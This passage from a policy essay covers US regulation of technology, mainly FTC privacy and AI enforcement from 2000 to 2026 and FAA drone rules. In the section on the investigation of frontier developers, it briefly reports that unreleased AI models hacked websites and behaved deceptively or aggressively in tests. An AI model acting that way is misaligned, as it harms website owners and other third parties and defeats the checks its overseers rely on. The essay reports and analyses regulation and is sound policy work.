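A year later, a new FTC survey found that 20% of busy commercial sites followed all four principles, according to the announcement reprinted by International Information Programs (2000). On May 22, 2000, the FTC asked Congress to make the principles compulsory for commercial websites and to let an agency set the details through ordinary rulemaking. It explained that Section 5 did not generally let it require companies to adopt privacy policies.

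This time the vote was three to two. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented and told the Senate that the report was "embarrassingly flawed". His *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online* (2000) called the recommendation an unwarranted reversal of the FTC's support for self-regulation. Commissioner Thomas Leary dissented in part. In *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he argued that a site's mere mention of privacy could make visitors think their privacy was well protected, and he preferred a law requiring clearer disclosures. His worry was well founded, since a notice can truthfully describe very intrusive practices. But clearer notices would help only people who read them and had another site they could use instead.

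Congress passed no general privacy law. Timothy Muris, President George W. Bush's choice for FTC chairman, took office in June 2001. That October he said it was too early to know whether Congress could write a workable privacy statute, and he promised instead to increase the FTC's privacy enforcement staff and budget by half.

### Consent orders as a guide to the law

The FTC already had a model for enforcement in its case against GeoCities, a popular service that hosted people's home pages. GeoCities had told new members that it would not share certain details, such as their income and education, without permission. The FTC alleged that it shared them anyway, and that it misled children about who was collecting their information. In the settlement, announced in August 1998, GeoCities agreed to post a clear notice of what it collected, why, and who would receive it, and to get parents' consent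 before collecting information from children aged 12 or under. Section 5 did not require any website to post such a notice. The FTC later asked Congress to impose on websites generally the requirements that GeoCities had accepted by agreement.

Later orders required more of companies. In 2009 Facebook changed its settings so that information some users had kept private, such as their friend lists, became public. The FTC charged it with deception. Under a 2011 settlement Facebook had to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings, run a comprehensive privacy programme, and have outsiders assess the programme every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion, a penalty the FTC could not have sought for the original conduct.

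In 2014 the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC's settlements worked like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. The FTC published its complaints and orders, kept the terms fairly consistent, and moved gradually from enforcing companies' own promises to expecting certain basic protections from everyone. Privacy lawyers consulted the settlements much as they would precedents. The FTC had been bringing such cases since the mid-1990s (Solove 2015).

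Critics such as the law professor Gus Hurwitz replied that common law comes from judges who hear both sides and explain their decisions. A complaint gives only the FTC's side. The company may settle because a trial costs more than compliance, even if the FTC's theory is weak, and the order binds nobody else. Congress also let the FTC seek penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency condemned in an earlier contested case against someone else, but it expressly excluded consent orders from this power.

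Solove and Hartzog accurately described how companies behaved, but their critics were right about what the law required. This difference had little practical effect until companies began to contest the FTC's cases.

### Three tests in court

Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. They obtained more than 619,000 payment card numbers, which led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). The FTC sued in 2012, alleging among other things that Wyndham kept card numbers in readable text and used passwords that were easy to guess. Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that Section 5 did not cover data security.

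Wyndham argued that the FTC lacked authority over data security, much as tobacco companies had successfully argued that the FDA lacked authority over tobacco. Congress had passed narrower laws on data security, such as COPPA, and the FTC itself had said in 2000 that it could not make companies adopt privacy policies. The Third Circuit unanimously rejected this argument in *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). It read the FTC's earlier statements as admitting only that the agency could not impose particular practices on every company, which did not stop it from suing one whose carelessness had injured its customers. Wyndham had also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets for failing to sweep up banana peels. The court answered that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

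Wyndham also complained that the FTC had never told companies what security it expected. The judges asked only whether Wyndham had fair notice of "what the statute itself requires" (quoted in Paul Hastings' *Caveat Vendor*), and found that it did, especially after the second break-in. The court thought that the FTC's published complaints could have helped the company see what was risky, but found the consent orders of little use because they contain no admission of liability and mostly set out future obligations. The ruling gave the common-law theory only partial support. Wyndham settled a few months later, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

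LabMD, a small medical testing laboratory, challenged an FTC order in court after an employee installed a file-sharing program that exposed a document with details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC had ordered the company to create a "reasonably designed" security programme, much as it had done in dozens of settlements. Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission*, assumed that LabMD's carelessness was unfair but vacated the order because it required the company to meet a vague standard instead of ordering it to stop a specific practice, and a court could not fairly punish anyone for breaking such an order. The order required a complete overhaul but included "precious little about how this is to be accomplished", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018).

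The FTC had used similar wording for more than a decade without a court ruling on it, because companies that had agreed to the terms had no reason to appeal. In 2019 the agency began writing more detailed orders, with requirements such as encryption and staff training. LabMD had stopped testing in 2014, partly, it said, because of the cost of the case.

*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) concerned a payday lender, not privacy. A court had ordered the lender to pay $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers. For decades the FTC had obtained such refunds in federal court under Section 13(b) of its act, which mentions only injunctions. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the power to grant injunctions does not include the power to order refunds. Justice Breyer pointed out that Congress had provided for refunds elsewhere in the act, with conditions that the FTC was avoiding. The agency can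 still seek refunds for violations of a rule, or after it wins a case in its own tribunal and then proves in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

The House voted to restore the power in 2021, but the Senate did not. The FTC's current leaders, both Republicans, still want it back. In April 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador told senators about a case in which the FTC stopped the distribution of intimate images but could not get compensation for the victims (VanDruff and Cahill 2026, *FTC Oversight Hearing*).

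### The commercial surveillance proposal

*AMG* made rules more valuable to the FTC, because the agency could seek both refunds and penalties for a first violation of a rule. On August 11, 2022, the FTC took the first step toward a rule on how companies collect, use and protect personal information. The commissioners voted three to two on party lines, according to IAPP's *FTC officially launches privacy rulemaking endeavor*.

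The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) questioned the notice-and-choice approach that the agency had promoted since the 1990s. It observed that few people have time to read privacy policies, that many services have become hard to avoid, and that "individual consumer consent may be irrelevant" where intrusive practices are so widespread. Its 95 questions ranged from children's data to discrimination by automated systems. This breadth was a weakness as well as a strength, because the FTC would have had to show that each practice it banned was prevalent and either unfair or deceptive.

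The FTC never published a proposed text. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, had long held that Congress should write privacy law. When a reporter asked him about the project that March, he said "We haven't really looked at it", according to Privacy Daily's *FTC Moving Forward With Trump-Compliant COPPA Rule* (2025). The FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* for spring 2025 still listed a "potential" rule, but the agency's *Regulatory Agenda* had dropped it by August 2026. The FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) describes the agency as a "cop on the beat" whose job is not to make the rules.

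A finished privacy rule might well have failed in court. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's rule on hard-to-cancel subscriptions because the agency had not followed the Magnuson-Moss procedure, according to *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* by Gibson Dunn, which represented the challengers.

Congress still has not passed a general privacy law. Its most serious attempts, in 2022 and 2024, had bipartisan support, but both bills would have overridden many state laws, and lawmakers from California and other states objected. A Republican bill introduced in April 2026 has the same problem, and in September a privacy expert called the chance of any general law that year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). States have meanwhile written their own laws, and Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama will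 join them in 2027. Agreement is easier on protecting children, but the Senate was skeptical of a children's bill that the House passed in June 2026 (Law360, *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*).

### Privacy enforcement on the four tests

A court upheld the FTC's authority over careless data security, but only in one case, *Wyndham*, and at an early stage. That ruling should survive the end of *Chevron* deference because the judges interpreted Section 5 themselves. The FTC did worse on remedies, because *LabMD* made it rewrite its standard order and *AMG* took away its quickest way to get money back for consumers.

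Case-by-case enforcement has lasted under every President since Clinton, partly because each new chairman can choose different cases without changing any rule. Under Ferguson, the agency has moved from novel Section 5 theories towards COPPA, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. The two more ambitious projects ended under later chairmen. Muris set aside the 2000 request within 17 months, and Ferguson let the 2022 rule lapse.

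The FTC quickly persuaded Congress to pass a privacy law for children, with unanimous commissioners, a narrow proposal and striking statistics. In 26 years it has not persuaded Congress to pass one for everyone else. The FTC's enforcement may have made the lack of a broader law easier to accept, since companies could say that someone was already policing privacy.

The FTC acted early at first, settling with GeoCities when most commercial websites were only a few years old, and privacy notices soon became normal. But notices did little to limit what companies collected, and the online advertising industry grew by relying on that freedom. The FTC did not begin work on a general privacy rule until 2022, and by then it was proposing to change how some of the world's largest companies made their money.

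## The FTC and AI, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". She mainly meant Section 5, the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the agency had already applied to online privacy. Congress has not changed Section 5's tests since 1994. Khan's commission punished a pharmacy chain partly because its AI system made more mistakes in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and it restricted a company whose software could write fake reviews. In December 2025 her successor's commission decided that the software company had broken no law. In July 2026 the commission proposed treating some undisclosed efforts to reduce bias in AI as deception.

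### Rite Aid's cameras

From 2012 to 2020 the Rite Aid pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of theft. Employees had loaded tens of thousands of pictures into the system, many of them blurry images from security cameras or phones. When a shopper seemed to match a picture, the system alerted staff, who might follow or search the shopper, or call the police. Thousands of these matches were wrong. Over five days, one picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

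The FTC announced a settlement with Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition in December 2023. Rite Aid had not told customers about the system, so the agency relied on unfairness instead of a broken promise, since shoppers could not avoid a risk they did not know about. The company had also not tested the system's accuracy, set standards for the pictures, or tracked false alarms. The FTC alleged that false matches were more common in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security and had to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them.

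The FTC needed no statute on facial recognition or bias to bring this case. But Rite Aid had little reason to challenge the agency's legal theory in court, because it had stopped using the system three years earlier and was in bankruptcy when it settled.

### The September 2024 cases

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three involved familiar schemes that promised customers an easy income from an online business, as Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* recounts, but with claims about AI added to the pitch. One of the sellers, Ascend, allegedly took at least $25 million from its customers. The fourth defendant, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. It agreed to pay $193,000.

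All five commissioners supported these four cases, and the Republican majority has since brought similar ones. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which claimed its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said the software was 53% accurate in tests on ordinary writing. Of the AI cases under Section 5, those about false claims of what a product can do are the easiest to bring, because the agency only has to compare the advertisement with the product.

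The fifth case, against Rytr, split the commission three to two. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with many functions. One, "Testimonial & Review", could turn a few words from a subscriber into a detailed review that included information the subscriber had never supplied. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In Rare Move, FTC Sets Aside Rytr Order for Burdening AI Innovation*.

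The FTC claimed that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive other people, which courts have long treated as a violation of Section 5 in itself. It also claimed that Rytr's review function was unfair because it was likely to fill the market with false reviews and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 16, 2024 banned the company from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials but let the rest of its business continue.

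Andrew Ferguson, then one of the two Republican commissioners, dissented. He argued that the FTC's theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since people can use any of them to write a false advertisement. He warned that treating a tool as illegal because someone might use it for fraud could strangle a promising technology "in its cradle".

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that placed undue burdens on AI innovation. The FTC set aside its Rytr order on December 22, 2025, which was the first result of the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

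Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only two commissioners left, explained their decision in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which listed three situations in which a company can be liable for supplying the means to deceive. It may provide the deceptive material, sell something inherently deceptive, or know or have reason to know that its customer will use the product to break the law. They found none of these in the complaint. Rytr had not written the advertising for anyone, and the complaint conceded that a customer could use the tool for an honest first draft. The high volume of reviews did not show that Rytr knew of any fraud, because the FTC had never alleged that anyone had published them. The unfairness claim failed too, they said, because the complaint contained no facts showing that consumers had been injured or were likely to be.

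The comparison with pencils is weak. Pencil makers do not sell a product specifically for writing testimonials, and few honest customers need thousands of reviews. Section 5 also covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC did not have to wait until someone was harmed. But Ferguson was right that the complaint had a serious gap. The case would have been much harder to dismiss if the agency had found a subscriber's false reviews on a real shopping site, which seems possible.

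No judge considered the FTC's reasoning for the Rytr order or for its reversal. Rytr agreed to both, so neither was contested. This is a problem for Solove and Hartzog's idea that FTC settlements work like common law, because a court usually hears from someone who wants to keep a precedent before overruling it.

The FTC's rule against fake reviews has lasted better than its consent order against Rytr. All five commissioners approved the rule in August 2024. It bans buying or selling fake reviews, including those written by AI. In the same month that the FTC released Rytr from its order, it warned ten companies that they might be violating the rule. The rule applies to people who trade in false reviews, a narrower target than software that can produce them. As a legislative rule, it is also harder to undo than a consent order.

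### Compulsory studies

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It can publish what it learns but must protect trade secrets. The FTC has used this power for two studies of AI. Each covered fewer than ten companies, so neither needed White House approval. The same threshold had limited the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot to nine participants.

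In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether the big cloud computing companies were gaining control of AI developers by investing in them instead of buying them, since a purchase would normally trigger a merger review. It asked for the agreements, the reasons for them, the investors' rights over decisions such as product releases, and the companies' own analysis of how the agreements affected competition.

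FTC staff published a report on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump's inauguration. It described Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors received shares of revenue or profits, some consultation rights, and access to technical and financial information that rivals could not see. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and for other firms to get computing power. Ferguson dissented in part. The study left a useful public record of previously secret contracts, but it has not led directly to any rule or lawsuit.

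The FTC began its second study under Ferguson on September 11, 2025, with a 3–0 vote. The study concerned companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner, and followed lawsuits by parents who blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides. The FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from users' attention, how they design and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

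The FTC does not seem to have published a report on companion chatbots. Some of the companies changed their products soon after the study began. Character Technologies, for example, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The orders may have contributed, but the firm also faced lawsuits, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. State officials have since gone further than the FTC. On October 14, 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

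### The proposal on accuracy

The administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress had not agreed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sought to advance the administration's goal under existing statutes. It instructed the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", and named Colorado's AI law as an example. The FTC had 90 days but took almost seven months, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. It released its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1, after a 2–0 vote.

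The FTC contends that AI companies have represented, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows, so a reasonable user expects an honest attempt at the best answer. It argues that if a company secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal, such as promoting an ideology, the user will probably be misled on a point that matters to them, which meets the legal definition of deception.

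Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes two qualifications the FTC made. An ordinary "hallucination", a false answer caused by the technology's limits, is not deceptive in itself, though a company could still deceive people about how often its system makes such errors. A company can also avoid liability by telling users about its other goals, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough, especially if the company's advertising still implies that the system simply tries to give the best answer.

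The FTC said that a company that secretly distorts its AI system's answers cannot defend itself by citing a state law that required the distortion. The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, but federal law takes priority when the two conflict. On this view, a state law that forces a company to deceive its customers would be "impliedly preempted".

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that the law covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. The FTC objected partly because the law covered disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages one group more than others, even unintentionally. A developer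 worried about liability might then quietly adjust its system's answers. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, S.B. 26-189, before the FTC issued its proposal, but the FTC maintained that the new version raises similar concerns because a developer might still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product.

### Whether steering is deception

Suppose a developer sells employers a program that ranks job applicants. Trained on past hiring decisions, it ranks women lower than men for warehouse jobs. The developer adjusts the scores to reduce the gap and does not tell its customers. Under the FTC's theory, an employer who expected the best prediction of job performance may have been deceived. But if past managers undervalued women, the adjusted ranking may be the more accurate one. The FTC would need to know which ranking was more accurate before it could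 call the adjustment a distortion.

Many critics made versions of this point. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argued that the FTC had misunderstood how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, objected that the proposal treats work to reduce bias as potentially deceptive, although every model already reflects its training data and its designers' choices. For instance, companies have to fine-tune facial recognition systems so that they work equally well on black and white faces.

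That example partly reconciles the proposal with the Rite Aid case. A facial recognition system that makes fewer false matches among Black shoppers is more accurate, which is what its buyer wants, so reducing those errors should not count as a distortion under the 2026 theory. The two approaches conflict where nobody can measure the right answer, or where a developer accepts a less accurate prediction to treat groups more equally. Khan's commission would probably have seen the adjustment in the hiring example as a sensible precaution, while Ferguson's could see it as evidence of a violation.

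Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) jointly objected that the FTC lacks authority for the policy, that its terms are too vague, and that it violates the First Amendment. The First Amendment argument relies on the idea that a developer makes editorial choices when it decides how its system answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned social media, the Supreme Court wrote that a government may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. The FTC can answer that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims. That answer works well against a company that advertises neutrality and secretly does something else, but less well against a company that has said little, because the FTC would have to infer both the promise and the breach.

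The proposal also drew some sympathy. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, wrote in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for medical, legal and financial help. That seems right, and a company that secretly tuned a chatbot to favour an advertiser's products would be deceiving people on almost any reading of Section 5. It is doubtful, though, that the same reasoning extends to every undisclosed choice about fairness.

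### Whether Section 5 can displace state law

The preemption claim is the weakest part of the proposal. According to the FTC itself, a developer that tells its customers about an adjustment is not deceiving them. The developer in the hiring example could therefore comply with both Colorado's law and Section 5 by adjusting its scores and telling employers what it had done. A state law conflicts with Section 5 in the strict sense only if it requires secrecy, and Colorado's original law required some disclosures about AI.

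Arnold & Porter suggested a fallback argument for the FTC. Courts sometimes set aside a state law that obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even if a company could obey both. The FTC could argue that Colorado's law pushes developers towards changes that are hard to explain to users. But Section 5 has existed alongside state consumer protection laws for decades, and many states modelled theirs on it.

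A policy statement also does not bind a judge. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the FDA's view that its approval of a drug's label blocked lawsuits under state law. The FDA had put that view in the introduction to a rule, without giving the states a chance to comment, and had reversed its long-standing position. The FTC is in a better position than the FDA was because it invited comments, but its theory is also new, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide the meaning of Section 5 independently.

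States and consumer groups also defended the laws themselves. EPIC (2026) argued that AI companies had broken their voluntary promises, so states had to act. In a comment by state attorneys general, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) told the FTC that any policy for the industry must reflect an accurate understanding of how AI models work.

The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have finalised it since. In August the agency issued a statement on disparate impact, which the advocacy group Free Press connected to the July proposal in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*. Even as a draft, the July proposal may affect companies, because developers now have a reason to document, or avoid, changes that a regulator could call ideological, and a developer that Colorado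 sues can cite the FTC's reasoning in its defence.

### The investigation of frontier developers

In 2026 AI companies disclosed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. On September 30 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency had opened the inquiry in the summer, before one of the most prominent incidents, involving an unreleased OpenAI model. A senior official described the inquiry to Reuters as an industry-wide search for dangers to consumers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The news came a day after technology executives signed a self-regulation accord at the White House.

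On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, were for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi. Outside organisations were to receive demands later. The FTC also planned to compel executives to testify, and by the end of the month it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

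Ferguson argued in September that the government should try existing law before Congress writes new law for AI. Khan had taken much the same view in 2023. That July, her staff sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information on ChatGPT's false statements about real people and on the company's data security. The FTC has announced no charges as a result.

If a developer tells the public that it tests every model for certain dangers and then skips the tests, the FTC has a deception case much like the one against GeoCities. A developer can reduce that risk by promising less, as websites could in the 1990s. Where nobody made a promise, the agency would have to prove unfairness. That would be difficult in these incidents because the companies had not put the models on sale, and the people whose websites the models attacked were often not their customers. *Wyndham* is some help as a precedent on careless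 security, but the loss in that case fell on the company's own customers, and no court has yet applied the theory to damage by an AI system still in testing.

METR's position is different because the FTC Act generally covers companies that operate for their own profit or that of their members. The FTC may therefore have no power to sue a genuine nonprofit under Section 5, but it can still demand documents from one. METR's records could be valuable evidence about what the developers knew, though evaluators may become more cautious about what they write down if they expect the government to ask for it.

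### Speed, breadth and reversal

Section 5 lets the FTC act without first deciding what AI is. The same few words covered a pharmacy's cameras, a chatbot sold as a lawyer, and the security of the most advanced laboratories. The agency also needed no new money or procedure to begin. It announced Operation AI Comply less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, while Congress was still holding hearings. That speed is an advantage over a rule that would take years to write, because AI products change every few months.

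The same flexibility lets a new majority change what the law means in practice while its text stays the same. In 2023, lawyers would have told a company that the FTC might punish it for doing too little about bias, while in 2026 they might say that the FTC could punish it for doing too much without disclosing it. After *Slaughter*, such changes may also come faster. Firms can partly protect themselves under both readings by disclosing what they do, but they have less reason to spend money on meeting an expectation that may change after the next election.

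Enforcement also usually begins after somebody has suffered harm. Rite Aid's system ran for eight years, and the order came three years after the company switched it off. This delay is tolerable for a misleading advertisement, because the FTC can stop the campaign and sometimes recover the money. It is much less acceptable for an AI model that could do serious damage in its first weeks. The frontier investigation may be an exception, since the FTC began asking questions before some of the incidents became public. Even so, the FTC has no power to approve a model before release.

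### AI enforcement on the four tests

No court has ruled on the FTC's more ambitious theories about AI. Rite Aid and Rytr settled, the frontier investigation has not led to a complaint, and the accuracy statement is still a proposal. The ordinary deception cases rest on decades of precedent and would probably survive a court challenge.

The FTC's AI actions have varied in how long they last. The agency has continued to bring cases about false claims for AI products under both parties, because commissioners of both parties voted for them. The current commission set aside the Rytr order after a year and six days. The Rite Aid order remained in force after Khan's chairmanship ended, but the company closed its last stores in 2025. If the accuracy statement becomes final, a later commission could withdraw it as easily as the current one set aside the Rytr order.

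Congress has neither endorsed nor overridden the FTC's approach to AI. It has given the agency one specific new task, enforcing the platform duties in the Take It Down Act. The 2025 Senate vote counts against the FTC's position on preemption, although courts give little weight to Congress's failure to pass a proposal.

The FTC's timing was best in false advertising cases. It stopped DoNotPay's claims while the market for AI legal help was still small. It was late with facial recognition, and it opened its companion chatbot study only after parents had sued over their children's deaths. It has started sooner with frontier models, but a contested case could easily take longer than the LabMD dispute, which took about five years from complaint to judgment, and developers now release new models several times a year.

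## The FAA, drones and learning software in aircraft

A company can sell a chatbot without anyone's permission, so the FTC can usually act only after something has gone wrong. But federal law forbids anyone to fly an aircraft without the FAA's approval, so a new kind of machine that fits none of the agency's rules has to stay on the ground until the agency finds a way to approve it. The FAA issued its first general rule for flying drones more than nine years after its first general policy on them. It still handles aircraft software that learns from examples one project at a time.

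### Rules that assumed a pilot on board

When Congress created the FAA in 1958, it defined an aircraft as any contrivance "now known or hereafter invented" for flight, and the current definition is nearly as broad. The FAA mostly needs to ask whether a machine flies, whereas the FDA's power to review a device before sale depends on its maker's intended use. If a machine flies, its owner must register it, the FAA must certify that it is airworthy, and its pilot needs a licence.

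The statute therefore covered drones fairly clearly, but the regulations under it assumed that somebody was on board. A pilot must watch for other aircraft and avoid them, display the airworthiness certificate at the entrance to the cabin or cockpit, and carry enough fuel to fly 30 minutes past the destination. A camera drone with no cabin and a 20-minute battery can't meet the last two requirements.

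For decades this hardly mattered, because the only people flying such machines were hobbyists and the FAA left them alone. In June 1981 it issued a circular of voluntary advice for model aircraft, such as staying below 400 feet and away from populated areas. It did not make hobbyists register their models or get licences.

By February 2007 about 50 American companies, universities and government bodies were developing some 155 designs, and some businesses were treating the 1981 circular as permission for paid flights. The FAA's notice of policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), stated that nobody could operate an unmanned aircraft "without specific authority". Government agencies could apply for authorisation, and hobbyists could keep following the circular. Everybody else needed an airworthiness certificate. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates,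 of which it had granted five, and these did not allow paid flights.

The 2007 policy classified flights by purpose rather than risk. An estate agent who photographed a house for a listing needed a certificate that the FAA did not offer, while a neighbour could fly the same model over the same house for fun. The FAA recognised that small, slow drones flown within the operator's sight might deserve their own category and said it was studying the idea.

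### The Pirker case

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, flew a $130 electric flying wing around the University of Virginia to film a promotional video. The FAA alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with traffic in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013 the agency fined him $10,000, its first civil fine for unsafe drone flying, according to AINonline's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015).

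The FAA accused Pirker of careless or reckless operation of an aircraft, a charge any pilot can face. It did not accuse him of breaking the 2007 notice, though it mentioned in its order that he had no pilot's licence and that a communications firm was paying him. He appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears challenges to FAA penalties, and argued that no valid rule covered model aircraft.

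In March 2014, NTSB administrative law judge Patrick Geraghty agreed with Pirker in *Huerta v. Pirker*. Geraghty thought the FAA's reading of "aircraft" would cover a paper aeroplane. He also reasoned that the agency would not have asked hobbyists to follow safety standards voluntarily if binding rules already applied to them. He concluded that the 2007 notice did not bind the public if it was a statement of policy, as it was labelled, and was invalid if the FAA had meant it as a legislative rule, because the agency had never published a proposal.

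The FAA appealed, and on November 18, 2014 the NTSB's members reversed the judge. They called the definitions of aircraft "as broad as they are clear" and noted that FAA regulations already treat kites and unmanned balloons as aircraft. The FAA's habit of leaving hobbyists alone did not change the word's meaning. The board ordered a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly, but in January 2015 he settled for $1,100 without admitting guilt, according to Insurance Journal's *Drone Pilot Who Challenged FAA Authority Settles* (2015).

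The board's reading of the definition was better. But the board left Geraghty's conclusion about the notice in place, because the charge of reckless flying did not depend on the notice. The FAA had shown that it could punish dangerous drone flights, but not that it could ban safe commercial ones by publishing a policy. It could still argue that the statute itself required a certificate, but by that argument nearly every hobbyist in the country was also breaking the law.

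### Exemptions by the thousand

By then Congress had passed the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of February 2012, which required the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent, to plan for drones and to issue a rule for small ones (under 55 pounds). The act also provided for six test ranges, which the congressional analyst Elias (2012) described in *Pilotless Drones*. Section 333 let the department approve some drones before the rule was ready, if their size, weight, speed and distance from airports and crowds made them safe enough. The department could also decide that a particular drone needed no airworthiness certificate.

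A company that wanted to film from a drone would petition the FAA for an exemption, list the regulations it could not meet, and explain how it would keep the flight safe without them. In place of the 30-minute fuel reserve, for example, it might promise to land with a set amount of battery left. The FAA attached conditions to each approval, typically requiring the operator to keep the drone in sight, fly by day and stay away from bystanders. It granted the first exemptions in September 2014, to six film and television companies.

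Demand soon outgrew the procedure. By August 2015 the FAA had received 2,500 applications, according to Fortune (2015), and was deciding similar ones in batches. It had also begun issuing "blanket" permission to use low-altitude airspace, so operators no longer had to ask about each location. FLYING Magazine counted 1,008 exemptions that month. By April 2016 the total had passed 4,500, according to the FAA's *Registration of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operated Under Exemptions* (2016), an increase of roughly 400 a month. The FAA's final list, *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*, has 5,541 entries.

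Most of the applicants were small firms. About 90% of the nearly 3,000 companies analysed by the industry association AUVSI had fewer than ten employees and less than $1 million in annual revenue, according to Precision Farming Dealer. The FAA still required drone operators to hold at least a private pilot's licence, so a two-person photography business had to hire a licensed pilot or have someone qualify as one. That licence takes at least 40 hours of flying, which doesn't teach anyone to operate a drone from the ground. AUVSI welcomed the exemptions but said they were no substitute for a rule.

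### The 2016 rule for small drones

The FAA released the rule, Part 107 of the aviation regulations, on June 21, 2016, sixteen months after proposing it, and it took effect that August. It covers drones under 55 pounds, which need no airworthiness certificate. The operator must keep the drone in sight, fly in daylight or twilight and generally stay below 400 feet. *Commercial Drone Operations Will Take Flight with FAA Final Rulemaking*, by the aviation lawyer Roberson (2016), explains that operators no longer need a licence for crewed aircraft. They must instead pass a written test on airspace, weather and the rules.

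Lawyers who compared the rule with the exemptions found that little else had changed. The rule "largely tracks" the earlier conditions, according to JD Supra (2016), and Cooley's *FAA Releases Small "Drone" Rule* (2016) also reports little loosening of the limits on how operators could fly. The main gain was that operators no longer had to apply for an exemption. A photographer could take the test and start work, and anyone who wanted to do more could ask the FAA for a waiver.

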